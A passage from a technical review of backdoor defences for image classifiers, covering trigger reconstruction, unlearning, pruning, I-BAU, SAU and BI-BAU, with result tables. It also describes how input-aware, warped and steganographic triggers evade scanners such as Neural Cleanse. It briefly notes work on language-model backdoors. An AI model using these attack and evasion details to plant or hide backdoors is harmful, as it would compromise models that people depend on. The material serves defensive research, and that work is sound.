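|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 0.97 | −0.03 | −0.97 |
| Yield | 0.02 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Stop | 0.01 | +0.01 | +0.99 |

Gradient ascent raises "yield" more than "stop" because it favours whichever other label was already ahead. If the model ends up classifying every triggered sign as "yield", the trigger still controls the output, even though the attack success rate, which counts only the attacker's label, is zero. Language models have no fixed label to restore, so *Patcher* (2026) trains them to refuse harmful prompts that contain the trigger.

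### Results on six models

Wang and colleagues compared retraining with the reconstructed trigger, with the attacker's original trigger, and with clean images alone. They measured every ASR in the table with the original trigger. All figures are percentages.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after: reconstructed trigger | ASR after: original trigger | ASR after: clean images only | Accuracy before | Accuracy after: reconstructed trigger |
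|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 99.90 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 93.37 | 98.54 | 97.69 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 97.40 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 95.69 | 96.51 | 92.91 |
| YouTube Face | 97.20 | 6.70 | 0.00 | 95.10 | 97.50 | 97.90 |
| PubFig | 97.03 | 6.09 | 1.41 | 93.30 | 95.69 | 97.38 |
| Trojan Square | 99.90 | 3.70 | 0.00 | 10.91 | 70.80 | 79.20 |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 71.40 | 78.80 |

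Retraining against the reconstructed trigger worked nearly as well as retraining against the original. The largest gap was in YouTube Face, where the attack success rate (ASR) was 6.70% after retraining with the reconstructed trigger and 0% with the original.

Accuracy fell most in the traffic-sign model, by 3.6 percentage points. The reconstructed trigger probably wasn't the cause, because retraining on clean images alone lowered accuracy by 4.5 points and retraining with the original trigger lowered it by 6.5. The Trojan models became more accurate after retraining because the attack had lowered their accuracy from 77.2%.

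### Why clean images sometimes suffice

When a backdoored model is trained on clean images, the gradients barely change the weights that carry the backdoor. The model already classifies most of these images correctly, so its loss on them is small, and the neurons that respond to the trigger are mostly inactive. This explanation fits the results for the four models with white-square triggers, whose ASR was still above 93% after one epoch of clean training.

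Wang and colleagues argue that the Trojan models responded differently because retraining on clean images only had to reset the few neurons the attacker chose, whereas poisoned training data spreads a backdoor through all the layers. Before retraining, the Trojan models also misclassified more clean images, so there were more errors to correct.

Longer training on clean images can reduce the ASR much further. In *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense*, Yue, Xia and colleagues (2022) gave the defender 2,500 images, 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and trained for 20 epochs with a high initial learning rate. Training on clean images alone cut the ASR of a small patch trigger from 99.6% to 12.8%. Unlearning with a Neural Cleanse trigger cut it to 3.6% and kept slightly more accuracy. Against a faint patch, clean training did slightly better, leaving an ASR of 2.5% compared with 3.0%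 for unlearning. The figures above 93% therefore reflect how little one epoch achieves, and a defender with no usable reconstruction can still try training on clean images for longer.

Clean training left an attack success rate of 68% for an attack that covered the whole image with faint stripes. Unlearning lowered the rate to 17%, but accuracy fell from 84.6% to 73.3%.

### When an approximate trigger is good enough

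How closely the reconstructed trigger must match the original depends on how the defender uses it. Wang and colleagues also tried pruning, which sets the outputs of selected neurons to zero without retraining the model. They pruned neurons in the second-to-last layer, starting with those that responded much more strongly to images with the reconstructed trigger than to clean ones.

In the traffic-sign model, removing 30% of the neurons cut the attack success rate (ASR) to nearly zero and lowered accuracy by 5 points. The top-ranked 1% of neurons were enough to activate the backdoor, but lower-ranked neurons could also activate it. In YouTube Face, whose second-to-last layer has only 160 neurons, pruning reduced accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead worked better, reducing the ASR to below 1% and accuracy by less than a point in all four white-square models.

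Pruning failed on Trojan Square. Removing 30% of the neurons cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1% but left the original trigger's at 87.3%. A defender would have seen only the first number and might have concluded that the repair had nearly worked.

In the Trojan models, the attacker's trigger and the reconstructed trigger relied on largely different neurons. Wang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons most important to each trigger and divided the number in both groups by the number in at least one. This overlap was 0.10 for Trojan Square and 0.12 for Trojan Watermark, compared with 0.58 to 0.89 for the white-square models. Pruning removed the neurons behind the reconstructed trigger but left most of those behind the attacker's trigger in place.

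Unlearning tolerates a poor match better because it can adjust weights throughout the network. But its success on the Trojan models says little about the quality of their reconstructions, since clean images had already brought the ASR down to 10.9% and 0%. The white-square models are a fairer test because clean images did almost nothing there. Among those four, the ASR left after unlearning rose steadily as the overlap fell:

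| Model | Neuron overlap | ASR after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.89 | 0.14% |
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.81 | 0.57% |
| PubFig | 0.78 | 6.09% |
| YouTube Face | 0.58 | 6.70% |

*Isolate Trigger* reports the same tendency in six other models, measuring each reconstruction by its average pixel difference from the original trigger. The closest reconstruction left an ASR of 0.04% and the least accurate left 2.60%, with the other four in order between them. The two worst reconstructions were both of stripes covering the whole image, which may be harder to unlearn for other reasons. Even an ASR of 2.60% would satisfy many defenders. The paper also notes that a defender who knows the target label can bring the ASR below 30% by unlearning with random images as triggers.

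A poor reconstruction can reduce accuracy even if it removes the backdoor. Yue and colleagues tested this with their own repair method, which makes the model's internal features for a triggered image resemble those for its clean version. Against the striped trigger, repair with a Neural Cleanse reconstruction gave an attack success rate of 3.6% and an accuracy of about 74%, compared with 0% and 81.9% with the real trigger.

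A defender can also retrain the model on many possible triggers instead of a single best guess. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, point out that if a wide range of patterns activates the backdoor, no single reconstruction can reliably come close to the original. They train a group of generators to cover that range and retrain the model on their output. When Yue and colleagues used these triggers in their own method, the ASR for a patch fell from 2.2% to 1.3%. But the generators require the trigger's size and position in advance, which a real defender usually doesn't know.

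Even retraining on the exact trigger doesn't guarantee a complete repair. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) reports that retraining models on the true trigger with correct labels brought the trigger's success rate close to chance in most cases, but other changes to the input often still activated the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that brief retraining on a few poisoned images could restore backdoors after several kinds of repair.

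### Several triggers, or every label

Wang and colleagues tested repeated rounds of searching and retraining on a traffic-sign model in which they had planted nine backdoors with the same target label. The triggers were white squares, one at each corner and edge of the image and one in the centre. Each worked more than 90% of the time. The first round removed only one, but after three rounds all nine had success rates below 5%.

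Three rounds were probably enough because the squares differed only in position, and nine unrelated patterns might take more. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so retraining against one square could weaken the network's response to the others.

A defender who can't tell which labels are infected can retrain against the reconstructed triggers for all of them. Wang and colleagues did this with a traffic-sign model in which all 43 labels were infected, and the average ASR fell to 2.83%. This adds little work because the defender has already searched every label. Retraining against one wrongly chosen label is worse, since *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) reports that a repair aimed at an uninfected label leaves the ASR intact.

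The 43-label test was favourable in one respect, because every label had a planted trigger and therefore a small reconstruction. In a model with one infected label, the other 42 reconstructions would be larger and cover more of each sign, so accuracy might suffer more. The stamped images must also be divided among all the triggers. Under the original recipe, each of the 43 triggers would appear on about 16 images, but in YouTube Face, with 1,283 labels, each would appear on only about six, so the defender would probably need a larger sample or more epochs.

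### How much retraining to do

Wang and colleagues found that the results depended little on the amount of data or the share of stamped images, but Yue and colleagues saw an effect with very small clean sets. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, or 500 images, unlearning still reduced the ASR substantially, while clean training barely changed it. But accuracy fell, because the search had produced a poor trigger from so few images. The ASR hardly changed as the clean set grew from 5% to 10% of the training data. With 20%, the model was more accurate after the repair than before it.

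The defender should keep some clean images out of both the search and the retraining. If the reconstructed trigger still works when stamped on those images, the model needs more retraining. If accuracy on the unstamped versions has dropped, the retraining has gone too far or the learning rate is too high. To help find the cause, the defender can retrain a second copy of the model on clean images alone for the same number of epochs. If that copy loses as much accuracy, as happened with the traffic signs, the trigger didn't cause the drop.

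Gradient ascent is harder to stop at the right point than training on triggered images with correct labels. With correct labels, the loss approaches zero as the model learns to classify the images, and the updates shrink. Gradient ascent increases a loss that has no upper limit. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) found in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* that one or two epochs of gradient ascent could work well on CLIP models when the true trigger was known, but that further training often made accuracy drop sharply.

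### Repairing CLIP with reconstructed triggers

Abdelraheem and colleagues' own method starts by making the backdoor stronger. They train a copy of the model on images that carry the trigger and the attacker's label, then subtract the resulting change from the original weights:

repaired weights = original weights − α · (copy's weights − original weights)

The number α controls the strength of the repair. The trigger was reconstructed with DECREE, which searches for a small pattern that gives all images similar internal representations. The target label was then inferred from the model's predictions on images with that pattern.

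As they increased α, the attacker's trigger kept weakening even after the reconstruction's success rate had reached zero. They therefore continued for about ten more steps, as long as the model kept at least 90% of its clean accuracy. The table gives results for the smaller of their two main models.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | ASR after gradient ascent | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
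|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 84.5% | 0.3% | 8.3% | 61.7% | 60.3% |
| Blended noise | 99.7% | 0.9% | 76.4% | 61.4% | 55.6% |
| Warp | 93.1% | 0.6% | 35.7% | 61.3% | 56.9% |

With the true blended trigger, the same method kept accuracy at 60.5%, about five points higher than with the approximation. On the larger model, they allowed a loss of only 2% of clean accuracy. The blended and warped triggers then succeeded at most 1.2% of the time, but the patch still succeeded 15.3% of the time. They could not try this repair on BadCLIP, an attack that optimises its patch for CLIP, because DECREE fails to detect it. When they used the true BadCLIP trigger on the larger model, the ASR fell from almost 100% to 0.1%.

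## Alternating trigger search and retraining

The methods described so far reconstruct a trigger first and then retrain the model. If the search misses the backdoor, or the defender picks the wrong label, the retraining is wasted. Minimax unlearning alternates between the two steps. The defender finds the single change that lowers the model's accuracy most when applied to all the clean images, briefly retrains the model to resist it, and then searches again on the updated model. Zeng and colleagues formulated the problem this way and solved it with the algorithm Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU).

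### The objective

Let θ stand for the model's weights and δ for a change that the defender adds to every image. The defender looks for the weights that solve

min over θ of max over δ of H(δ, θ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ C

where H(δ, θ) = (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

H is the average loss on the n clean images xᵢ with δ added, measured against their correct labels yᵢ, and C limits the size of δ. The inner search looks for the δ that maximizes this loss, and the outer search looks for the θ that minimizes that maximum.

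The formula doesn't include a target label because the defender doesn't know it. Neural Cleanse pushes images towards one candidate label at a time, whereas I-BAU pushes them away from their correct labels. A planted trigger also does this, whatever its target label is, so one search covers every possible target.

The search can also find a universal perturbation that nobody planted. Removing it uses up a round of retraining, and the search may not find the planted trigger until a later round. If even the worst δ eventually leaves the loss close to zero, no trigger within the size limit can work on the clean images. The defender can't be sure that this has happened, though, because the search may have missed the worst δ.

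Ordinary adversarial training has a similar formula but uses a separate change for each image. For 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the inner search would adjust about 15 million numbers. A shared δ has only 3,072, one for each colour value in a 32 × 32 image.

### Why simple alternation is unstable

The obvious way to solve the problem is to compute a universal perturbation with Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm, train the model on images with the perturbation added, and repeat. Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times on a CIFAR-10 model with a white-square backdoor. The attack success rate (ASR) varied widely between runs, and within a run it fell slowly and erratically.

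Part of the trouble is that the perturbation algorithm computes a change for one image at a time and adds the changes together, so they can cancel out.

The larger problem is the gradient used to update the weights θ. Simple alternation treats δ as fixed while it adjusts θ, although a different θ would lead the search to a different δ. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when δ exactly maximizes the loss, because small changes in δ then hardly affect the loss. A real search stops short of the maximum, where small changes in δ still matter. Zeng and colleagues add that the theorem requires a convex loss, which deep networks don't have.

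### The implicit hypergradient

I-BAU keeps the unfinished search and corrects the gradient instead. Let δ(θ) be the change that the search returns for weights θ. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights has two parts:

∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ

The first part is the ordinary gradient, with δ held fixed, and the second accounts for how δ changes. At an exact maximum, the slope ∂H/∂δ is zero, so the second part vanishes and the shortcut is correct. Otherwise, the defender needs dδ/dθ, the rate at which the search result changes with the weights.

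Following the search step by step to get this rate would take a lot of memory. Zeng and colleagues derive it from the condition for a finished search, ∂H/∂δ = 0. If the weights change slightly and the search finishes again, the slope must still be zero, so the direct effect of the new weights on the slope and the effect of the new δ must cancel:

(∂²H/∂δ²) · dδ/dθ + ∂²H/∂δ∂θ = 0

Solving for the unknown rate gives

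dδ/dθ = −(∂²H/∂δ²)⁻¹ · ∂²H/∂δ∂θ

The formula strictly holds only where the slope is zero, but Zeng and colleagues use it as an approximation before δ is fully optimized. They argue that methods based on second derivatives usually tolerate some error in those derivatives. They call the corrected gradient the implicit hypergradient.

A function of two single numbers shows the effect. Take H = θδ − δ²/2 with θ = 2. The slope in δ is θ − δ, so the loss is highest at δ = 2. For any θ the highest loss is θ²/2, whose gradient is θ, so the true gradient here is 2. Now suppose the inner search stops early, at δ = 1:

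- The naive gradient, ∂H/∂θ, equals δ, which is 1.
- The remaining slope, ∂H/∂δ, is 2 − 1 = 1.
- The second derivative in δ is −1 and the mixed derivative is 1, so dδ/dθ is −(−1)⁻¹ × 1 = 1.
- The corrected gradient is 1 + 1 × 1 = 2.

The naive gradient is half as large as it should be. If the search had stopped at δ = 0, the naive gradient would have been 0 and the weights wouldn't have changed, while the corrected gradient would still have been 2.

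The correction is exact in this example because the curvature is constant. If instead H = θδ − δ⁴/4, the curvature varies with δ, and the true gradient at θ = 8 is again 2. Stopping the search at δ = 1.5 gives a gradient of 1.5 without the correction and about 2.2 with it. Stopping at δ = 1 gives 1 without it and about 3.3 with it, so the correction can increase the error when the search is far from finished.

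The formula also assumes that the search is moving toward a point with zero slope, not toward the edge of the allowed range. If the size limit in the first example were 1, the true maximum would be at δ = 1, and the right gradient would be the naive value of 1 rather than the corrected value of 2. This is one reason to set a generous limit.

### The algorithm and its settings

Each round of I-BAU has four steps:

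1. Set δ to zero.
2. Take gradient steps on δ that raise the average loss, keeping δ within the size limit.
3. Estimate the correction with an iterative solver.
4. Add the correction to the ordinary gradient and take one step on the weights that lowers the loss.

The solver runs for only five rounds and never builds the full matrix of second derivatives in δ, which would have about 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image. Memory use doesn't grow with the number of search steps, since the correction depends only on the final δ.

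Zeng and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for both searches in their main experiments. They limited the L2 norm of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to 10. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, this is enough to change every colour value by 0.18 or to turn 33 black pixels white.

A limit smaller than the attacker's trigger can exclude that trigger from the search. On traffic signs, Zeng and colleagues tested limits of 0.5, 5, 10 and 20, as well as a search restricted only by the valid brightness range, against a watermark trigger with a norm of 8.7. The defence worked whenever the limit exceeded the trigger's size, and larger limits hardly affected clean accuracy, so they recommend a large limit. However, they tested only one trigger, on a task where retraining rarely hurts accuracy.

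### What the theorems assume

Zeng and colleagues prove that the estimated hypergradient approaches the exact one as the inner search takes more steps. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth, that its second derivatives don't change too abruptly, and that the search converges to a single point. It also assumes that the loss is strongly convex in δ, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. But a search for a maximum needs strong concavity, where the loss curves downwards instead, as the function θδ − δ²/2 does. The loss of a deep network has neither property. It can have many separate peaks, and the search may end on a different one each time. So the theorem gives a reason for the correction but doesn't guarantee convergence for the networks in the experiments.

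Their other results concern new images. For a linear model, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the error rate on new images carrying δ is at most

(error rate on the clean set) + 2B(X + C)/√n + 3√(ln(1/ξ) / 2n)

where B limits the size of the weights, X the size of the images and C the size of δ. The first term also counts images carrying δ that the model classifies correctly by less than a chosen margin. The corresponding bound for ordinary adversarial training has an extra factor in its second term, the square root of the number of input values, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10. Sharing one δ therefore makes robustness easier to transfer to new images, at least in linear models.

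The neural network version replaces the second term with one that depends on the size of the weights in every layer and keeps the last term. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is 5 percentage points with 5,000 images and 37 points with 100, so the theorem guarantees very little to a defender with a small clean set.

The measured gaps were much smaller. Zeng and colleagues repaired an 18-layer network and used the attacker's trigger to compare its error rates on the clean set and on new images. The rates differed by 0.35 percentage points with 5,000 clean images, 0.71 with 2,500 and 1.67 with 500.

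### Results on small images

The main experiments used a network with six convolutional layers. The attacker had poisoned 20% of the training images, and the defender had 5,000 clean ones. The table compares I-BAU with Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, in percentages. In the all-to-all attack, the trigger is a white square, and the target for each class is the next class.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR, Neural Cleanse | ASR, I-BAU | Accuracy before | Accuracy, Neural Cleanse | Accuracy, I-BAU |
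|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square (BadNets) | 98.28 | 8.76 | 12.30 | 84.94 | 83.42 | 83.35 |
| Blended Hello Kitty | 99.78 | 33.96 | 12.96 | 84.82 | 83.08 | 82.30 |
| Smooth pattern | 99.24 | 46.88 | 18.30 | 85.34 | 83.72 | 83.46 |
| Trojan watermark | 99.96 | 6.02 | 3.42 | 84.92 | 81.76 | 83.58 |
| All-to-all | 85.02 | 82.88 | 10.46 | 86.38 | 85.38 | 80.34 |

I-BAU had no advantage against the white square. Both methods brought the ASR close to 10%, which Zeng and colleagues treat as chance level for ten labels. I-BAU did much better on the two patterns that cover the whole image, for which a search for a small mask is poorly suited. The largest difference was in the all-to-all attack, which infects every label, though I-BAU's repair lowered accuracy by six points in that case.

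The CIFAR-10 models lost accuracy during retraining, so the stopping point matters. Zeng and colleagues reported I-BAU's results at the point where the model had lost about as much accuracy as it did under the most effective competing defence. A real defender has no such reference and can't measure the ASR either, so the practical rule is to continue until clean accuracy has fallen as far as the application allows.

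On traffic signs, the ASR was at most 5.1% for all eight attacks after 100 rounds of I-BAU. Clean accuracy rose in every case because the defender's 5,000 images were new training data for these models. For the all-to-all attack, I-BAU reduced the ASR from 95.4% to 0.04%, while *TABOR* left it at 47.1%.

Several triggers at once were harder to remove. With seven triggers and seven target labels in one CIFAR-10 model, I-BAU reduced the average ASR from 98.4% to 13.0%, but accuracy fell from 86.0% to 77.4%. It also needed more than 200 rounds, whereas one round was usually enough for a single trigger with one target. Neural Cleanse detected none of the seven triggers. Neural attention distillation, the repair guided by a fine-tuned copy of the model, did about as well as I-BAU here, with an ASR of 10.9% and an accuracy of 77.4%. On traffic signs, however, its accuracy fell to 10.8%, partly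 because it flips images at random during training, which changes the meaning of a sign.

Zeng and colleagues also reduced the clean set in steps, using the watermark trigger on CIFAR-10:

| Clean images | ASR, Neural Cleanse | ASR, I-BAU | Accuracy, Neural Cleanse | Accuracy, I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 6.5% | 7.0% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| 500 | 25.7% | 5.2% | 78.2% | 80.1% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 4.0% | 84.1% | 76.9% |

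With 100 images, I-BAU still removed the backdoor, though accuracy fell by eight points, while Neural Cleanse had no useful effect. But Zeng and colleagues note that I-BAU finds the two Trojan triggers, including this watermark, more easily than others because the attacker optimised them, so a white square or a blended picture would have been a harder test.

I-BAU is also fast. It took an average of 6.82 seconds to bring the ASR below 20% on CIFAR-10, compared with 384.92 seconds for Neural Cleanse. On a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes instead of ten, I-BAU took 7.84 seconds and Neural Cleanse took 1,865. These times exclude the extra rounds a defender would run because they wouldn't know when the ASR had fallen far enough. The same experiments also needed more rounds on two other models of graphics card, for unexplained reasons.

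The formula covers only a change the defender can add to every input, which suits pixels better than words. Zeng and colleagues also report low attack success rates for warped, input-aware and semantic triggers, but they tested each on a single CIFAR-10 model. None of their experiments used more than 43 labels or images larger than 32 × 32 pixels.

### Independent tests

The widest comparison is *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of 20 attacks and 32 defences that run under common settings. Wu and colleagues evaluated 11,492 combinations of attack, defence, dataset, network and poisoning ratio. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU did relatively well at all five poisoning ratios, from 0.1% to 10%, except against a few attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning and Neural Cleanse were less consistent, and often did worst at the middle ratios. I-BAU's results also changed little when Wu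 and colleagues varied one of its settings, whereas methods that prune neurons were very sensitive to theirs.

Most defences in the benchmark did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64 × 64 images. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports results for I-BAU under the same benchmark settings, and Zhu and colleagues tested I-BAU again in 2026. The table shows the ASR (%) remaining after I-BAU in each test, alongside Zeng and colleagues' own results.

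| Trigger | CIFAR-10, original paper | CIFAR-10, 2023 | CIFAR-10, 2026 | Tiny ImageNet, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 12.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 98.3 |
| Blended picture | 13.0 | 14.0 | 46.4 | 93.0 |
| Smooth pattern | 18.3 | 21.8 | – | 88.0 |
| Faint stripes | – | 1.3 | 93.6 | – |
| Narcissus | – | – | 99.7 | – |

I-BAU's success against the white square on CIFAR-10 is well established. On Tiny ImageNet, it failed even against that trigger, whose ASR Neural Cleanse reduced to 0.1% there. Wei and colleagues don't explain the failure. I-BAU's main attraction for models with many labels is that its search doesn't slow down as labels are added, but this is worth little until somebody finds settings that work on Tiny ImageNet.

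The two results for faint stripes are hard to reconcile. In the 2023 test, the attacker added the stripes to 10% of the training images and left all labels correct, so every image of the target class must have carried them. That model's clean accuracy was 84.5% before the repair, compared with 88.8% in the 2026 test. Wu and colleagues found with another attack that heavier poisoning can make a backdoor easier to remove, because the model fits clean images less well and retraining changes its weights more. The same effect may explain part of the difference.

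Across eight attacks, Zhu and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 33.8% after I-BAU and 28.1% after Neural Cleanse. Most of I-BAU's average comes from two attacks, the stripes and Narcissus, which leave the training labels correct and mix the trigger with real features of the target class. Neural Cleanse also failed against both. The researchers who retested I-BAU, like Zeng and colleagues before them, had a method of their own in the comparison, so they had less reason to tune I-BAU carefully.

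### Shared adversarial unlearning

Wei and colleagues object that I-BAU relies on a single δ for all images, although an attacker can compute a different trigger for each. Their method, Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), returns to a separate change for each image. Training against every small change to an image that fools the network lowers accuracy and may do little to remove the backdoor.

SAU keeps a copy of the original backdoored model to identify which weaknesses in the partly repaired model are relevant to the backdoor. Suppose the attacker's target is "airplane" and the defender is changing a picture of a ship. If both models now classify the picture as "airplane", the change may be using the backdoor. If the original model still classifies it as "ship" but the repaired model classifies it as "frog", the change exploits a new weakness. If the original model classifies it as "airplane"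 and the repaired model as "frog", the change no longer produces the target label after the repair. Only the first case matters for removing the backdoor, and Wei and colleagues call such an image a shared adversarial example.

The reasoning behind this is short. If a triggered image fooled the original model and still fools the repaired one, both give it the attacker's label, so it must be a shared adversarial example. Wei and colleagues use this to prove that

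backdoor risk ≤ restricted adversarial risk ≤ ordinary adversarial risk

Backdoor risk is the ASR on the clean set. Ordinary adversarial risk is the share of those images that some allowed change can make the repaired model misclassify. The restricted risk counts only shared adversarial examples, except on images where the trigger failed even before the repair, where it counts all adversarial examples. Lowering the restricted risk therefore lowers an upper bound on the ASR that is tighter than ordinary adversarial risk. The proof assumes that the attacker's change to every image is within the defender's size limit.

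SAU alternates between two steps. For each clean image, it takes five gradient steps to find a change that raises the loss of both models while keeping their predictions similar. No colour value may change by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then updates the repaired model to lower the ordinary loss on clean images plus a penalty of

−ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the repaired model gives to the original model's wrong answer on the changed image. The penalty is 3.5 when p is 97% and 0.01 when p is 1%. It therefore fades as the model unlearns the wrong label, but like gradient ascent, it doesn't name the right one.

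SAU usually did far better than I-BAU on the triggers that I-BAU handled poorly. The table gives the ASR (%) that remained after SAU in the same tests as before.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, 2023 | CIFAR-10, 2026 | Tiny ImageNet, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Blended picture | 6.1 | 8.0 | 0.1 |
| Smooth pattern | 4.2 | – | 1.0 |
| Faint stripes | 1.7 | 35.2 | – |
| Narcissus | – | 10.3 | – |

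The ASR alone makes some of these repairs look better than they are. *BackdoorBench* therefore also measures robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model labels correctly. For the blended trigger on Tiny ImageNet, SAU left an ASR of 0.06% but a robust accuracy of only 25.3%, about half its accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, 29% of the images with the blended trigger got a wrong label other than the attacker's. I-BAU left a similar share, 33%, even though it trains on the correct labels, so the penalty can't be the only cause. The blended trigger probably also makes the images harder to recognise.

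SAU also reduced accuracy more than I-BAU did in the later test. Zhu and colleagues found that, across the eight attacks, SAU lowered the average ASR to 10.0% and average accuracy from 89.9% to 83.8%, while I-BAU kept accuracy at 86.8%. A defender who suspects a simple patch in a small model gains little by accepting this larger loss of accuracy.

The size limit is a weakness of SAU too. SAU failed against a warped trigger on Tiny ImageNet, where the largest change to a colour value averaged 0.348, above the limit of 0.2. It succeeded on CIFAR-10, where the average was 0.172. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to the limit, but that can't be the whole explanation, because SAU removed a white-square trigger on both datasets, and a white square can change a dark pixel by nearly 1. The proof's guarantee doesn't cover triggers that exceed the limit, but SAU can still remove some of them.

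As with other repairs, brief retraining on a few poisoned images can bring the backdoor back. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) showed this for I-BAU, and Zhu and colleagues showed it for SAU.

Zhu and colleagues designed a successor, BI-BAU, to repair models more thoroughly. It searches for changes that fool the original backdoored model but not the model under repair. It also favours changes that shift the model's internal features in the direction associated with the backdoor. BI-BAU lowered the average ASR over the same eight attacks to 1.4%, with an accuracy of 85.6%, and took about as long to run as I-BAU and SAU.

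They then attacked their own method, BI-BAU, by training the backdoor to use nearly the same internal features as ordinary images of the target class. BI-BAU still reduced the attack success rate to 2.3% for a blended trigger and 9.6% for a patch, but accuracy fell from about 92% to 75%.

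## When the trigger changes from input to input

Neural Cleanse searches for one mask and pattern that work on every clean image, and I-BAU searches for one perturbation δ. If an attacker computes a new trigger from each image, there is no such shared change to find. The model then responds to how the trigger matches the image, which no fixed set of pixels can capture.

### Why one patch isn't enough

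Suppose an attacker has a secret rule that picks one dark pixel in each 100-pixel picture, depending on the picture's content. The attacker paints that pixel white and trains the model to give the target label whenever the chosen pixel is white. The attack changes one pixel per picture and works every time.

Now suppose the rule picks each of the 100 positions equally often, and the defender's patch doesn't affect which pixel the rule picks. A white patch of one pixel works on 1% of pictures, and a patch of 30 pixels works on 30%. The patch needs 99 pixels to reach the 99% success rate that Neural Cleanse requires. If 40 pixels are enough to reach an ordinary label by imitating its natural features, the search will probably find a similar 40-pixel change for the infected label. The infected label's mask is then about as large as the others, so its anomaly index is low.

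The attacker can also train the model to respond only if the chosen pixel is the only one painted white. A one-pixel patch still works on 1% of pictures, but a larger patch works on none.

### Three attacks

*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) trains the classifier alongside a generator network that produces a trigger for each picture. About a tenth of the time, a training picture gets its own trigger and the target label. Another tenth of the time, it gets a trigger made for a different picture and keeps its correct label, which teaches the classifier to ignore mismatched triggers. The training also penalises the generator for giving different pictures similar triggers.

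On CIFAR-10, this attack had a success rate of 99.3%, and the model's accuracy on clean images was 94.7%. The model still correctly classified 88.2% of images carrying triggers made for other images.

In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) use a slight warp as the trigger. They choose random displacements for a 4 × 4 grid of points, interpolate them smoothly across the picture, and apply the same warp to every image. The resulting pixel changes still vary from image to image. For example, a simpler distortion might shift a row of four pixels one place to the right and repeat the first pixel. This turns 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 0, 0, 1, which darkens the third pixel, and 1, 1, 0, 0 into 1, 1, 1, 0, which brightens it. Adding the same fixed pattern to both rows could not produce both changes.

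Nguyen and Tran's first models learned pixel-level traces of the warp instead of the warp itself, and Neural Cleanse detected them. They therefore added a "noise mode", in which some training images have a randomly altered version of the warp and keep their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.6%, and the model correctly classified 93.6% of images with an altered warp. The warp is also hard for people to see. Forty people who had learned how the attack works mistook 38.6% of warped traffic signs for genuine images, compared with 8.7% of signs with a patch.

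Both of these attacks require control over training. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes one that requires only poisoning the data. It uses steganography, the practice of hiding messages in images. An encoder network hides a short text, such as the name of the target label, in a picture as faint noise that depends on the picture, while a decoder network learns to read the text back. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on a 200-class version of ImageNet. The backdoored model's accuracy on clean images was 85.5%, compared with 85.8% for a model without the backdoor.

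### What the defender sees

The input-aware models for digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10 all passed Neural Cleanse, with anomaly indexes below 2. When Nguyen and Tran trained without borrowed triggers, a trigger made for one CIFAR-10 picture also worked on the others, and the index rose to 9.43. Making triggers look different is therefore not enough to defeat Neural Cleanse. If each trigger works on every picture, the search can succeed by finding any one of them.

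The warp also evaded Neural Cleanse on all four datasets that Nguyen and Tran tried. On digits and CIFAR-10, the backdoored model's anomaly index was even lower than a clean model's. For a CIFAR-10 model with airplane as the target label, Neural Cleanse reconstructed a large pattern much like the airplane shape it found in a clean model, so it had found natural features instead of the warp. Unlearning that pattern would probably teach the model to discount airplane shapes and leave much of the backdoor in place.

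Li, Li and colleagues saw a similar failure when their encoder generated the trigger. Neural Cleanse's reconstructions roughly matched the trigger when it was a white square, either used as a patch or blended faintly into the image, but were "meaningless" when it was the encoder's noise.

ABS still has to build one patch or simple filter that works across images, even though it does not compare mask sizes. Wang, Mei and colleagues compared their own method, FeatureRE, with ABS and several other scanners. They trained 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 models for each type of trigger and gave every scanner ten clean images per class. The table shows how many of the 20 models FeatureRE and three of the older scanners each detected.

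| Trigger | ABS | DeepInspect | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Photo filter | 13 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Warp | 11 | 11 | 9 | 18 |
| Input-aware | 3 | 4 | 2 | 19 |

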